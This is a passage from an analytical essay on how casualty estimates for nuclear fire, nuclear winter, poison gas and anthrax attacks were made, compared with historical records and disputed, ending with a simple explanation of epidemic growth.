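The distance at which a bomb delivers a given amount of heat therefore grows with the square root of yield. Places with the same overpressure lie at distances that grow with the cube root, so a larger bomb delivers more heat to them:

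Q ∝ W / (W^(1/3))² = W^(1/3)

Postol assumed that the Hiroshima bomb had a yield of 12.5 kilotons. A one-megaton bomb has 80 times that yield, and the cube root of 80 is 4.3, so a house that receives 5 psi from the larger bomb should receive 4.3 times as much heat as one that received 5 psi at Hiroshima. Allowing for haze, he estimated 12 to 13 calories per square centimetre at Hiroshima and about 45 for the megaton bomb, or roughly 3.6 times as much. That is enough to ignite almost any household material in view of the fireball. People at this distance would therefore face the same blast as at Hiroshima, but many more fires nearby.

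The extent of the fires is harder to estimate. Daugherty, Levi and Von Hippel (1986), in *Casualties Due to the Blast, Heat, and Radioactive Fallout*, calculated that fires from a one-megaton explosion would reach 8 kilometres if their edge always fell at the same overpressure. Postol assumed 12 kilometres, where the bomb would deliver about 10 calories per square centimetre, enough to ignite curtains, and 2 psi, enough to knock out interior walls, overturn stoves and break gas lines. The area inside 12 kilometres is more than twice the area inside 8, and about 40 times the area that burned in Hiroshima. The gap between the two methods widens as yield grows. For 100 kilotons, they give radii of about 3.8 and 4.5 kilometres, and the areas differ by a factor of only 1.4.

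A larger fire also kills a larger share of the people inside it. The mass fire at Hiroshima took about 20 minutes to develop, and everyone in it was within about 2 kilometres of its edge. Someone at the centre of a fire with a 12-kilometre radius would have six times as far to go, through streets full of rubble. Postol cited simulations of such a fire in which the average air temperature at ground level exceeded the boiling point of water, even in a lightly built city.

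He applied both methods to an attack with 100 one-megaton bombs, one over the centre of each of the 100 largest American urban areas.

| Assumption | Killed (millions) | Injured (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima death rates at each overpressure | 14–15 | 22–23 |
| Everyone within 9.5–13 km dies in the fire | 36–56 | 3–11 |
| Only people whom the blast injured die in the fire | 27–33 | not given |

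Fire raises deaths and lowers injuries because it kills many people whom the blast method counts as wounded. Postol's assumption that nobody escapes is extreme, but deaths would still double if everyone unhurt by the blast escaped (last row).

Daugherty and colleagues used a less drastic rule. They assumed that everyone would die except in the outermost 2 kilometres of the fire, where half would die and a third would suffer severe injuries, roughly as in Hiroshima. For a 12-kilometre fire in a uniformly crowded city, that is equivalent to killing everyone on 383 square kilometres:

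π × 10² + 0.5 × π × (12² − 10²) ≈ 383

Scaling from Hiroshima by blast pressure gives a circle with a radius of 8 kilometres in which about half the people die, which is equivalent to killing everyone in about 100 square kilometres. The fire method predicts nearly four times as many deaths, not counting those outside the fire. The ratio is lower for real cities because suburbs are less crowded than city centres. Using real population data and fire radii from 8 to 15 kilometres, Daugherty and colleagues found that including fire multiplied deaths by 1.5 to 4.1.

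The choice of method also affects whether an attack looks limited. Postol estimated that 101 one-megaton bombs aimed at military factories would kill 25 to 37 million people if fires spread as he assumed. That is more than the blast method predicts for an attack on the centres of the largest cities. He expected 23 million deaths with 500-kiloton bombs and about 8 million with 100-kiloton bombs, although he thought more people could escape the smaller fires.

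No attack has tested either method. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded in a 1979 study, excerpted in Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War*, that despite intense research there was no basis for estimating the probability of a mass fire. Postol accepted that the radius of his fire was very uncertain, but pointed out that it would have to be less than 7 kilometres for his estimate to fall to that of the blast method. Most people would then have to survive where the heat reached 45 calories per square centimetre. This is good evidence that the blast method's estimates are too low for megaton bombs, but it does not show by how much.

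Official estimates have also changed greatly for reasons unrelated to fire. In March 1974 the American defence secretary, James Schlesinger, told a Senate subcommittee that a limited Soviet attack on military targets might cause 15,000 to 25,000 casualties. By September his estimate for an attack on missile silos was about a million deaths. After outside experts questioned its assumptions about bombs and shelters, the defence department estimated 3.2 to 16.3 million deaths for attacks on missile, bomber and submarine bases. For a similar attack, Daugherty and colleagues calculated 13 to 34 million deaths, including those from fallout.

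### Why American planners counted only blast

The historian Lynn Eden investigated why planners who knew what had happened in Hiroshima left fire out of their calculations. In *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* (2004), William Burr of the National Security Archive summarised her book *Whole World on Fire* and added new evidence. According to Burr, Eden traced the omission to a "blast damage frame" that began with the bombing campaigns of the Second World War. Air Force analysts studied the damage they already knew how to predict. By the early 1950s, their system of vulnerability numbers predicted blast damage to different kinds of target with considerable accuracy. When the government tested a bomb near a wooden house in Nevada in 1953, it made the house highly fire-resistant so that it could measure the blast. Planners improved their blast estimates from such tests but learned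 little about fire.

In 1952 analysts at RAND, the Air Force's research organisation, expected a five-megaton bomb to cause a firestorm out to four miles. In 1960 a new joint staff drew up the first integrated American plan for nuclear war. George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, complained to the president that the plan measured damage only by blast, and Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, made the same complaint. The planning staff replied in 1961 that firestorms "may or may not occur" and cited Nagasaki as a city where the bomb had not caused one, though Eden and Postol argue that fire swept up the valley there as if up a chimney.

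In the 1980s the physicists Harold Brode and Richard Small developed a method for predicting fire damage and claimed it could be as reliable as blast prediction. The planning staff never adopted it. In the early 1990s the staff's deputy director, Vice Admiral Michael Colley, ended the research because he considered fire unpredictable and any fire damage a bonus.

Leaving out an uncertain effect such as fire looks cautious to a planner who must guarantee that a factory will stop working. Because fire might fail to destroy the factory, the planner counts on blast alone and assigns more bombs. *City on Fire* (Eden, 2004) argued that this practice allowed planners to demand a far larger arsenal than they needed. Leaving out fire also makes an estimate of civilian deaths too low, since unpredictable fires still kill people. British planners before 1940, by contrast, assumed a high casualty rate.

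The physicist Peter Zimmerman (2005) disputed Eden's account in *Whole World on Fire*, a review that shares her book's title. He accused her of alleging a conspiracy to hide the effects of fire, and argued that secrecy, pressure and institutional inertia were sufficient explanations. He also pointed out that planners had no reliable way to calculate mass fires before the 1980s. Brode (2005) answered in *Book Review on Fire* that Eden's research was thorough and that planning might have been different if researchers had put as much effort into fire as into blast. He too doubted that there had been a conspiracy.

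The two explanations are compatible, since planners lacked a method partly because nobody had paid for one. But one of Burr's documents suggests more than inertia. In 1957 John Morse, a naval officer at the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote about a Pentagon study that had found smaller weapons could do the required damage if planners counted effects they usually ignored. According to Morse, the Pentagon suppressed the study and destroyed every copy. He mentioned fallout but not fire, so the document shows resistance to counting additional effects in general.

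Zimmerman also criticised Eden's main example for using a ground burst, which reduces the range of the blast and so makes fire look more important. But Brode and Burr both describe a burst 1,500 feet above the Pentagon. Burr gives a yield of 300 kilotons and says 40 to 65 square miles would burn. Brode agreed that a higher burst might damage ordinary buildings over a larger area, but thought the lower one reasonable against a strong building with several underground levels.

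### From burning cities to failed harvests

Fires can also affect people far away. In 1983 Richard Turco, Owen Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published *Nuclear Winter* in *Science*. They argued that smoke from burning cities and forests could block enough sunlight to chill whole continents. Their forecast depends on a sequence of steps, and an error in any step carries through to the result.

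The first two steps determine how much soot the fires produce. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, uses an equation from research on forest fires. For a single fire it amounts to:

Soot = area burned × fuel per unit of area × share of fuel that burns × soot per unit of fuel burned

Suppose that a bomb burns 11.4 square kilometres, as at Hiroshima, in a district with 20,000 people per square kilometre. Toon and colleagues used a baseline of 11 tons of fuel per person in 2007. If all of it burns and 2 per cent turns into soot, the fire produces about 50,000 tons:

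11.4 × 20,000 × 11 × 0.02 ≈ 50,000

A hundred such fires produce 5 million tons of smoke. The density and the 2 per cent are only illustrative. A study of Washington cited by the National Academies found between 3.2 and 37.9 tons of fuel per person, depending on the kind of district. With those figures, one bomb would produce between about 15,000 and 173,000 tons of smoke.

The third step is how high the soot rises. In the lower atmosphere, rain and settling remove it within days or weeks. The stratosphere, which begins roughly 10 to 15 kilometres up, has almost no rain, so soot can stay there for years. Soot also absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, so soot near the top of the lower atmosphere can rise further without heat from the fire.

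Soot high in the atmosphere reduces the sunlight reaching the ground. Land cools quickly and oceans slowly, rainfall changes within about two weeks, and damage to the ozone layer lets in more ultraviolet light. Once smoke blocks most of the sunlight, adding more causes little further cooling. Crops fail if the growing season becomes too cold, dark or dry. Whether people starve depends on food stocks, trade, what farmers plant next and how much grain goes to animals.

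### What earlier fires can show

The city fires of the Second World War provide evidence about the fires a nuclear war would start, chiefly how much of a district a mass fire consumes. *A Review of the Physics of Large Urban Fires* (Brode and Small, 1986) used historical fires to illustrate how large fires behave. But modern cities contain different materials and follow different fire standards, and the National Academies committee warned that old fires may be poor analogues. It also found that researchers know little about how rubble burns compared with standing buildings.

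The wartime record contains much less evidence about how high the smoke rose. According to Postol, American pilots over Japan reported that hot air from fires threw their aircraft up from 15,000 to 17,000 feet within seconds. These reports show that the updraughts were strong, but nobody measured how much soot reached the stratosphere.

The wartime fires did not cause an obvious change in climate either. Between February and August 1945, American raids burned about 178 square miles of Japanese cities. A hundred fires of Hiroshima's size would burn 440 square miles, about two and a half times as much. In 2018 Alan Robock and Brian Zambri looked for cooling after the 1945 raids and could not separate any effect from natural variation. This is weak evidence against nuclear winter, because the raids were spread over six months and may have sent up far too little soot to cool the climate measurably.

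Other events test the later steps. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 put millions of tons of sulphur into the stratosphere and cooled the world by about half a degree Celsius, which shows that particles at that height can alter the climate. In the same year, burning oil wells in Kuwait produced enormous quantities of smoke, which Sagan had warned might disrupt farming in South Asia. The smoke darkened the Gulf region, but Asian harvests were unharmed because little of it reached the stratosphere. Smoke from Canadian forest fires in 2017 did enter the stratosphere. It rose from about 12 to 23 kilometres over two months as sunlight warmed it, much as nuclear winter researchers had expected soot to do.

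No earlier event combined all the steps from fire to food loss, and precedent is weakest for the effects on food. Ecologists have studied gradual warming extensively, but the National Academies committee cautioned that reversing their results cannot show how crops and ecosystems would respond to sudden cooling.

### The main estimates

Turco and colleagues assumed a war of about 5,000 megatons that produced some 225 million tons of smoke. They calculated that land temperatures could fall to between −15 and −25 °C. They also found that as little as 100 megatons dropped on large cities could bring months of freezing weather. The amount of urban area burned therefore mattered more than the number of bombs or their total yield. Their model represented the atmosphere as a single column of air and left out the moderating effect of the oceans. Later in the 1980s, models that included winds and oceans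 predicted milder, shorter cooling.

Interest revived in 2007, when Robock, Toon and colleagues considered a war between India and Pakistan with 100 bombs of 15 kilotons each. They assumed that 5 million tons of soot would reach the upper troposphere and that sunlight would then lift it into the stratosphere. In their model, average global temperature fell by about 1.25 °C for several years. In a separate study of a war between the United States and Russia, Robock and colleagues assumed 150 million tons of soot and calculated a fall of 7 to 8 °C.

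In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, re-examined the hypothetical war between India and Pakistan. They simulated the fires instead of assuming how high the smoke would rise. The 100 simulated fires produced between 3 and 4 million tons of soot, but only about 0.2 million tons rose above 12 kilometres. They concluded that significant global cooling was very unlikely.

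In 2022, Lili Xia and colleagues extended the sequence to famine. They combined climate simulations with models of crops and fisheries to estimate how many people would have no food by the end of the second year. The table shows four of their cases.

| Soot (millions of tons) | Weapons | Direct deaths (millions) | People without food (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 | 255 |
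| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 | 926 |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 | 2,512 |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 | 5,341 |

The numbers in the last column are based on the assumptions that countries stop trading food and farmers do not switch to hardier crops, both of which raise the estimate. But the estimate leaves out shortages of fuel and fertiliser and the violence that hunger might cause. Most importantly, Xia and colleagues started from an assumed quantity of soot in the atmosphere. If the Los Alamos figure is right, 100 bombs of this size would not cause the famine described in the first row.

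### The dispute over soot

The 2007 estimate of the soot that reaches the stratosphere is about 25 times the Los Alamos estimate. Most of the gap arises because about 94 per cent of the soot in the Los Alamos simulation stayed below the stratosphere. The simulated fires produced more than half as much soot as the earlier work had assumed.

Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen replied in 2019 that Reisner's group at Los Alamos had chosen an American suburb with too little fuel and had stopped the simulation after 40 minutes, although cities can burn for hours. Reisner's group then ran further simulations with much more fuel and stood by its conclusion.

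A denser fuel supply produces more soot and also a hotter fire, which lifts the soot higher. In 2020 a third group, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, found that its result depended on the assumed fuel density. With dense fuel, the soot reached the stratosphere and dimmed sunlight for about four years, but with sparse fuel it stayed low and fell out within weeks.

The amount of fuel in a crowded city is therefore a central question, and the two main methods of estimating it can disagree by a factor of ten. One method multiplies population density by an estimate of fuel per person. At 11 tons per person, a district with 20,000 people per square kilometre contains 220 kilograms of fuel per square metre. The National Academies report 14 to 21 kilograms per square metre from surveys of buildings and land use in American cities. Part of the difference arises because American cities are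 far less crowded. At 1,500 people per square kilometre, 11 tons per person comes to about 17 kilograms per square metre, which is within the surveyed range.

The rate of 11 tons of fuel per person may not apply to crowded and poorer cities. A survey of homes in Kanpur, India, found an average of 30 kilograms of combustible material per square metre of floor. At that density, each resident would need about 370 square metres of floor for housing alone to supply 11 tons. Shops, factories, vehicles and stored fuel would add to the total, but the comparison suggests that a constant amount per person could overestimate the fuel in an Indian city.

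A fire model without moisture omits one process that lifts soot higher and another that removes it from the air. When damp air rises in a plume, its water vapour condenses and releases heat, which pushes the plume higher. In 2022 Nathaniel Tarshish and David Romps calculated that plumes from city firestorms need this heat to reach the stratosphere, but the Los Alamos fire simulation had left it out. Moisture also produces rain, which washes out soot, and the National Academies committee called this removal a major unknown.

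Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, describes scientists as divided. The National Academies committee did not settle the dispute; it ran no models and did not link its scenarios to particular outcomes. The scenarios involve 2,000, 400 and 150 warheads and a single detonation, all with yields of one megaton or less. The committee noted that many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of large warheads, which no longer exist in those numbers, and that countries would probably use around half of their weapons. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects of*, which covered the study's release, described a call to study the range of possible outcomes rather than concentrate on extreme cases.

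The committee considered the steps involving fire, emissions and human behaviour the most uncertain. It recommended that several groups run their models on the same inputs. This would show whether the groups disagree about the fire, the rain or the climate, which is hard to tell while each group chooses its own city and fuel.

Uncertainty also grows along the sequence. Suppose five steps are each uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. If all the errors were in the same direction, the result would be off by a factor of 32. If the errors were independent, some would cancel, and the typical range would be a factor of about five. A forecast of famine deaths therefore cannot be as precise as a forecast of deaths from blast, even if every model in the sequence is good.

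### Deaths far from any target

In the estimates by Xia and colleagues, famine threatens 9 to 18 people for every one the bombs kill directly. The number of people left without food per weapon varies between wars. It is about 2.6 million in the smallest war and about 1.2 million in the largest, although the weapons in the largest are nearly seven times as powerful. Additional bombs fall on smaller cities or ones already hit, and more soot does less harm once harvests have mostly failed.

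The four factors still describe deaths in the target area, but famine deaths depend on the total soot in the stratosphere and on food supplies, so a forecaster cannot estimate them per bomb and multiply by the number of bombs. The death rates from Hiroshima do not help in estimating famine deaths, because one burning city could not cause a famine. Two wars with equal numbers of direct deaths could have very different effects elsewhere. If one burned dense city centres in dry weather and the other killed mainly through fallout from attacks on missile silos, the first could send far more soot into the stratosphere. If rain removed the soot before it reached the stratosphere, just as many people would die in the burning cities, but harvests elsewhere would be largely unaffected.

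## Poison gas and biological weapons

Forecasts about poison gas are easier to check than forecasts of nuclear famine, because armies used about 125,000 tons of gas in the First World War. Between the wars, many people predicted that aircraft would soon wipe out cities with it. By the Second World War, the main powers had far more gas than armies had used in the First, yet none of them used it on any significant scale against soldiers or cities in Europe. There is much less evidence about biological weapons, and published estimates of how many people they could kill are far higher than the death tolls of the best-known outbreaks.

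### Gas casualties in the First World War

*Trauma-toxicology*, a medical review, attributes about 90,000 deaths and 1.3 million other casualties to gas. More than half of the deaths in such totals are Russian, and the Russian figures are largely guesswork. Germany, France, the British Empire and the United States kept better records. Together they had about 652,000 gas casualties, of whom 26,600, or 4 per cent, died.

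In the First World War, gas killed a much smaller share of its casualties than shells and bullets did. Augustin Prentiss, an officer in the American Chemical Warfare Service, later estimated that 4.3 per cent of gas casualties had died, compared with 24 per cent of other battle casualties. Gas caused about 1 per cent of the war's roughly nine million military deaths.

British figures for the Western Front show that the death rate changed a good deal from one period to another.

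| Period | Main gas | Deaths | Other casualties | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–May 1915 | Chlorine | 350 | 7,000 | 5% |
| December 1915 – August 1916 | Chlorine | 1,013 | 4,207 | 19% |
| July 1916 – July 1917 | Various | 532 | 8,806 | 6% |
| July 1917 – November 1918 | Mustard gas | 4,086 | 160,526 | 2.5% |

The early figures are probably too low. In *Callinicus*, the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane (1925) estimated that gas clouds caused at least 20,000 casualties among poorly protected British troops and killed at least a quarter of them. That is at least 5,000 deaths, more than three times the number in the first two rows. Men who died before they reached a doctor may account for some of the difference.

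The death rate in the last row, 2.5 per cent, is low partly because of who counted as a casualty. Mustard gas blisters the skin as well as damaging the lungs, so it disabled many soldiers whose respirators had saved their lives. Haldane reported that some men on both sides deliberately touched contaminated earth to get away from the front. The rate is therefore a poor guide to how deadly gas would be for people without masks.

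Advocates of gas had expected far more from it. According to an article from NDU Press (2020), the publisher of the US National Defense University, they reasoned that gas would win the war by killing more of the enemy. The developer of one British gas weapon calculated that large-scale production would cut the cost of killing a German to sixteen shillings. J. E. Mills of the Chemical Warfare Service later said that one ton of mustard gas could in theory kill 45 million people, but that a ton used at the front had caused about 29 casualties, one of them fatal.

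### Forty-two tons for London

In December 1928 the Earl of Halsbury, a British lawyer, told a peace meeting that 42 tons of mustard gas could kill everyone in London. He called that amount a flea bite compared with what an enemy could bring over the city in twelve hours, according to the Otago Daily Times' *A Fearful Possibility* (1928). According to a longer newspaper report, *Gas Warfare*, he described the figure as theoretical, since the gas would have to spread evenly over the area from Richmond to Barking Creek.

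At the rate Mills gave for the front, 42 tons would cause about 1,200 casualties and 42 deaths. This is also a poor forecast for London, since most of the soldiers had masks, unlike most Londoners in 1928. But it shows how much the theoretical figure depends on assuming that no gas is wasted. In war nearly all of it was, because it drifted away, soaked into the ground or landed where nobody was.

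Halsbury also extrapolated from the first gas attack at Ypres, in April 1915. He recalled the losses there and asked what would happen to Londoners under a gas "a thousand times more powerful". But a gas that kills at a thousandth of the dose does not kill a thousand times as many people, because wind and walls still keep most of it away from them, and any dose beyond the lethal one adds no deaths.

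Airminded's *When war does come* (2012) reproduces popular pictures of such an attack. In one, a single aircraft has got through a city's defences, and panicked bus passengers collapse before they reach a shelter. The accompanying text predicted that such an attack would bring death to "hundreds of thousands, or to millions" and expressed the hope that people who understood this would stop their rulers from going to war. Writers with that purpose had a reason to choose the most alarming figure. Halsbury argued instead that only the threat of reprisals could protect London.

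Some forecasts of gas warfare contained plain mistakes. Haldane described a calculation in which a misplaced decimal point had turned one cubic metre into a cube ten metres on each side. This inflated the volume a thousandfold, so ten aircraft seemed enough for an attack that would have needed ten thousand. He added that most people who predicted gas attacks had made no calculation at all.

### Haldane's case for gas

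Haldane's *Callinicus* defends chemical warfare. Haldane had been wounded by bombs and had breathed chlorine to test respirators, and he thought a septic shell wound was much worse than the gas. He warned readers that he could not be impartial because he was something of a chemist. His main evidence was that mustard gas had caused 150,000 British casualties but killed fewer than 4,000 of them, or one in 40, and left only about one in 200 permanently unfit, while shells killed one in three of their casualties. He concluded that an army could use mustard gas to win ground with far fewer deaths on both sides.

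Haldane based his estimate of what gas would do to a city on a real bombardment. In March 1918, German guns fired 150,000 mustard gas shells over a few nights into an area near Cambrai of about 20 square miles, the size of central London. The shells caused 4,500 casualties, including 50 deaths. Haldane guessed that Londoners with gas masks would suffer perhaps ten times as many casualties, or 45,000, of whom 500 would die at the Cambrai death rate. He thought the same number of high-explosive shells would have damaged almost every house and killed tens of thousands.

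This method was better than Halsbury's because it kept the area and the number of shells fixed and used a death rate from an actual attack. Its weakness was that it assumed people had masks, which Haldane wanted the government to provide in London and other large towns but which it had not provided by 1925. He believed that explosives would probably be the greater danger even to people without masks, since closed upstairs rooms keep out most gas and civilians, unlike soldiers, can leave a contaminated district, but the attack at Cambrai could not test that belief.

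Two years later, in *Gas Warfare Is Not Cruel*, Haldane answered a newspaper article by Halsbury. Some writers had calculated that 2,000 tons of phosgene, a gas that damages the lungs, would smother central London. Haldane replied that the containers would bring the weight to at least 5,000 tons, and that no country had the several thousand bombers needed to carry it. The same weight of incendiary bombs, he wrote, could start several thousand fires and burn out large parts of the city. *Poison Gas Warfare* reports that Fritz Haber, the German chemist who had organised the first gas attacks, similarly dismissed the gassing of a whole large city as fantasy and said the same amount of high explosive would do far more harm.

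Haldane was right about the danger of fire from air raids. He wrote in 1925 that a raid with ten or twenty times as many aircraft as any earlier raid on London might surround a district with burning streets and kill a good proportion of its inhabitants. This happened in Hamburg in 1943.

His forecasts about technology were less reliable. He expected future chemical weapons to resemble those of the First World War, because chemists already knew most of the simple compounds that evaporate easily. In the late 1930s, however, German chemists discovered the first nerve agents, which disrupt the nervous system and kill in much smaller doses than phosgene. He also recognised that releasing the energy inside atoms would allow almost unlimited destruction, but believed that people would take holidays on the moon before anyone managed it. Physicists could only bombard atoms with particles, and about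 one particle in a million hit its target. He compared this to firing keys at a safe from a machine gun a mile away. He did not foresee a chain reaction, which supplies its own particles.

### Why armies did not use gas in Europe

Fear of retaliation is the best-supported explanation for restraint in Europe. Germany stockpiled about 27,600 tons of mustard gas, while Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States together stockpiled more than 205,000 tons. Legro (2000) concludes in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?* that fear of Allied retaliation significantly influenced at least the German armed forces.

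Fear of retaliation explains much less about the Pacific. The political scientists Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald, in *The Culture of National Security*, argue that the United States had no need to fear Japanese gas, and that gas would have been extremely effective against soldiers in caves and tunnels. The American Legion (2013) cites scores of other wars in which one side had chemical weapons and did not use them, even though the other could not have responded in kind. Price and Tannenwald may overstate how safe the United States was. Until Germany surrendered in May 1945, an American gas attack on Japan might have ended German restraint in Europe. But that danger had passed by the summer, when American planners were considering gas for the invasion of Japan.

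Germany was also poorly prepared. According to Legro, many of the newest agents were not available in usable weapons when the war began, and raw materials became scarcer. This is a good explanation for Germany's restraint in 1939 and 1940 but a weaker one for the later years, when it had both mustard gas and nerve agents. British civilians also had gas masks by then, as Haldane had recommended, so an attacker could expect a surprise raid to do less harm.

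Many officers doubted that gas was worth using, because it hampers an advancing army almost as much as a defending one. In April 1918 German guns shelled Armentières so heavily with mustard gas that German soldiers received orders to stay out of the ruins for two weeks. Legro finds that early victories with conventional weapons led Germany to give gas less emphasis. The officers' doubts fit the rapid campaigns of 1939–41 well, but not the fighting for Japanese-held islands, where the American general Alden Waitt assessed gas favourably.

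The last explanation is that leaders and soldiers thought gas was wrong, or feared that others would condemn them for using it. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned its members from using chemical and biological weapons against each other in war, though it allowed them to make and store such weapons. The evidence on how strongly people held this view is mixed. *Military attitudes on the chemical weapons taboo* analyses a secret survey of a representative sample of American enlisted soldiers in Hawaii in 1944. Up to 91 per cent supported using chemical weapons against Japan, but 67 per cent supported this only in retaliation, and 24 per cent were willing to use them first. These answers rule out a general refusal to use chemical weapons, but are compatible with a rule against using them first. The survey also did not cover the leaders who made the decision.

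These explanations reinforce one another, because an army that expects little from gas needs only a modest fear of retaliation or disgrace to leave it unused. The evidence for a norm is strongest where gas looked most useful and retaliation least likely, as in the Pacific in 1945, although the war ended before the planned invasion could test that norm.

Halsbury and Haldane both wrongly expected gas to play a large part in the next great war. The number of weapons used, one of the factors in the four-factor equation, turned out to be almost zero. Since nobody gassed a European city, the war did not show which of them had the better estimate of deaths.

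### Where gas did kill

Restraint in Europe did not extend to wars elsewhere. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36, and Japan used mustard gas and another blistering agent in China. Neither Ethiopia nor China could retaliate with gas, and their soldiers had little protection against it. Both cases support the explanation that fear of retaliation prevented gas use in Europe. Italy's case also shows how limited the norm against gas was, because Italy had ratified the Geneva Protocol.

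Germany kept gas off the battlefield in the Second World War but used it to kill well over two million people in its extermination camps, most of them Jews. This was more than twenty times as many as gas killed in the First World War. The death rate from gas was low in that war because soldiers had masks and were in the open air, so it did not indicate how many prisoners would die when locked in sealed rooms. A forecast based only on how armies would use gas would have missed nearly all the deaths it caused in the Second World War.

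Gas returned to the battlefield on a large scale in the Iran–Iraq war of 1980–88, when Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iranian troops. Nicholls, in *Chemical weapons table*, gives about 100,000 casualties and 20,000 deaths, with a question mark beside each figure. If they are roughly right, about 20 per cent of the casualties died, five times the rate in the better First World War records and close to the rate Prentiss gave for other weapons. Haldane's argument that gas was humane depended on one substance and on good respirators, and it did not apply to nerve agents.

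In 1988 Iraq also attacked the Kurdish town of Halabja, in its own territory, with gas and killed about 5,000 people. This attack came closest yet to the gassed cities imagined between the wars. The residents had no effective protection, and the death toll was of the same order as all recorded British gas deaths between 1915 and 1918. The toll was still far below Halsbury's forecast for London, but it casts doubt on Haldane's suggestion that gas would harm a town less than explosives, even if the inhabitants had no masks.

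### Estimates for anthrax

Most published estimates for a large biological attack concern anthrax, a bacterial disease that is often fatal when people inhale its spores but does not normally spread from person to person. In 1970 an expert committee of the World Health Organization considered the release of 50 kilograms of anthrax over a city of 5 million people in a developed country. *Anthrax as a Biological Weapon* reports that the committee expected 250,000 casualties, of whom 100,000 would die without treatment.

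The Office of Technology Assessment's *Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993) estimated that 100 kilograms of anthrax spores released over a city the size of Washington could kill between 130,000 and 3 million people. Population density and weather account for the range. The Office assumed between 3,000 and 10,000 unprotected people per square kilometre, which changes the death toll by a factor of about three. Weather changes it by a further factor of about seven because it affects the size of the area exposed.

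Dividing by weight gives 2,000 deaths per kilogram for the WHO estimate and between 1,300 and 30,000 for the later one by the US Office of Technology Assessment. The WHO's figure falls within the later range, but this is weak confirmation because neither estimate came from an observed attack. The Office called its assumptions "somewhat arbitrary" and offered the results mainly for comparing types of weapon. It also assumed an efficient attack on unprotected people. Later writers often repeated its most striking comparison, that anthrax could kill as many people as a hydrogen bomb or more.

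Actual outbreaks have been far smaller. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk. According to the State of Oregon, at least 77 people fell ill over 39 days, and 66 of them died. In the autumn of 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and senators, and 22 people fell ill and five died.

| | People ill | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
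| WHO estimate, 1970 | 250,000 | 100,000 |
| Office of Technology Assessment estimate, 1993 | not given | 130,000–3,000,000 |
| Sverdlovsk accident, 1979 | at least 77 | 66 |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | 22 | 5 |

### Exaggeration or too few attempts?

The lowest estimate is about 1,500 times the number of deaths at Sverdlovsk. This does not show that the estimates are too high by that factor, because neither outbreak matched the conditions they were made for. The release at Sverdlovsk was an accident, and outside estimates of its size differ by a factor of more than a thousand, so nobody can reliably calculate deaths per kilogram from it. The letters contained small amounts of anthrax and went to particular addresses. Once the first cases came to light, American doctors knew what they were treating, and thousands of people who might have inhaled spores received antibiotics.

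The Sverdlovsk outbreak supports the forecasters' assumption about how deadly inhaled anthrax is, since about 86 per cent of the known patients died. It is much weaker evidence of how many people a deliberate attack would expose, and most of the disagreement is about that number.

The outcomes of past attacks are better evidence of what attempts usually achieve. In 1993 the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo tried to cause an anthrax outbreak in Tokyo and made nobody ill. If attackers often fail, the estimates poorly predict a typical attack, even if they are correct about a successful one. Ackerman and Pate, in *Assessing the Threat of Mass-Casualty Bioterrorism*, wrote that the 2001 anthrax letters had turned biological terrorism from a largely theoretical possibility into a reality. This is true, but the letters killed five people, which does not show how likely an attack that kills 100,000 is.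 Jennifer Fisher Wilson, in *Biological Terrorism*, called the probability of the large attacks in such estimates debatable even after 2001.

A short record can rule out some probabilities but not others. Suppose that one attempt in 100 would kill 100,000 people and the rest would kill nobody. The average is then 1,000 deaths per attempt, but ten attempts in a row would all fail about 90 per cent of the time:

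0.99^10 ≈ 0.90

If half of all attempts succeeded, the chance of ten failures in a row would be about one in a thousand. A series of failures is therefore strong evidence that mass killing with germs is not easy, but it is almost no evidence against a small chance of a very large attack. The people who have tried so far may also have been less capable than those who try next.

The record is also incomplete. Japanese forces deliberately spread plague and other diseases in China during the Second World War, and estimates of the deaths range from thousands to hundreds of thousands. The war, poor records and natural outbreaks make the true figure very hard to establish. If the higher estimates are right, biological weapons have already caused deaths on the scale of the WHO's forecast, though over years and in many places.

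The governments best able to carry out such an attack have mostly chosen not to. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969. According to the State of Oregon, he did so for practical reasons, since the weapons were militarily unproven, they might endanger American troops, and the United States did not want other countries to acquire cheap weapons of mass destruction. The Soviet Union joined the treaty banning them in 1972 but kept a large secret programme. The number of deaths has therefore been small partly because governments mostly chose not to use these weapons and partly because an attack is difficult, much as with gas in Europe.

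### Contagion and the threshold at one

Twice as many gas shells or anthrax spores can harm at most about twice as many people, and usually fewer. But victims of a contagious disease infect others, so the number of cases depends mainly on R, the average number of people each infected person infects.

If I₀ people catch the disease at first, they infect I₀ × R others, who infect I₀ × R² in turn. After n generations of infection, the number of new cases is:

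Iₙ = I₀ × Rⁿ

With 100 initial infections and two new cases per case, the tenth generation alone contains 100 × 2^10 = 102,400 cases. With 0.8 new cases per case, each generation is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out. The total number of cases, including the first 100, is then:

I₀ / (1 − R) = 100 / 0.2 = 500

The next table compares a change in the initial number with a change in R.

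| Initial infections | New cases per case | New cases in tenth generation | Total by tenth generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.8 | 11 | 460 |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 110 | 4,600 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 5,800 | 17,100 |
| 100 | 2 | 102,400 | 204,700 |

Ten times as many initial infections produce ten times as many cases, as with an ordinary weapon. But raising R, the average number of people each case infects, from 0.8 to 2 multiplies the total by almost 450. When R is 2, doubling the initial infections only brings the epidemic forward by one generation. A forecaster who knew exactly how much was released, but not whether R was above or below one, would have very little idea of the death toll.

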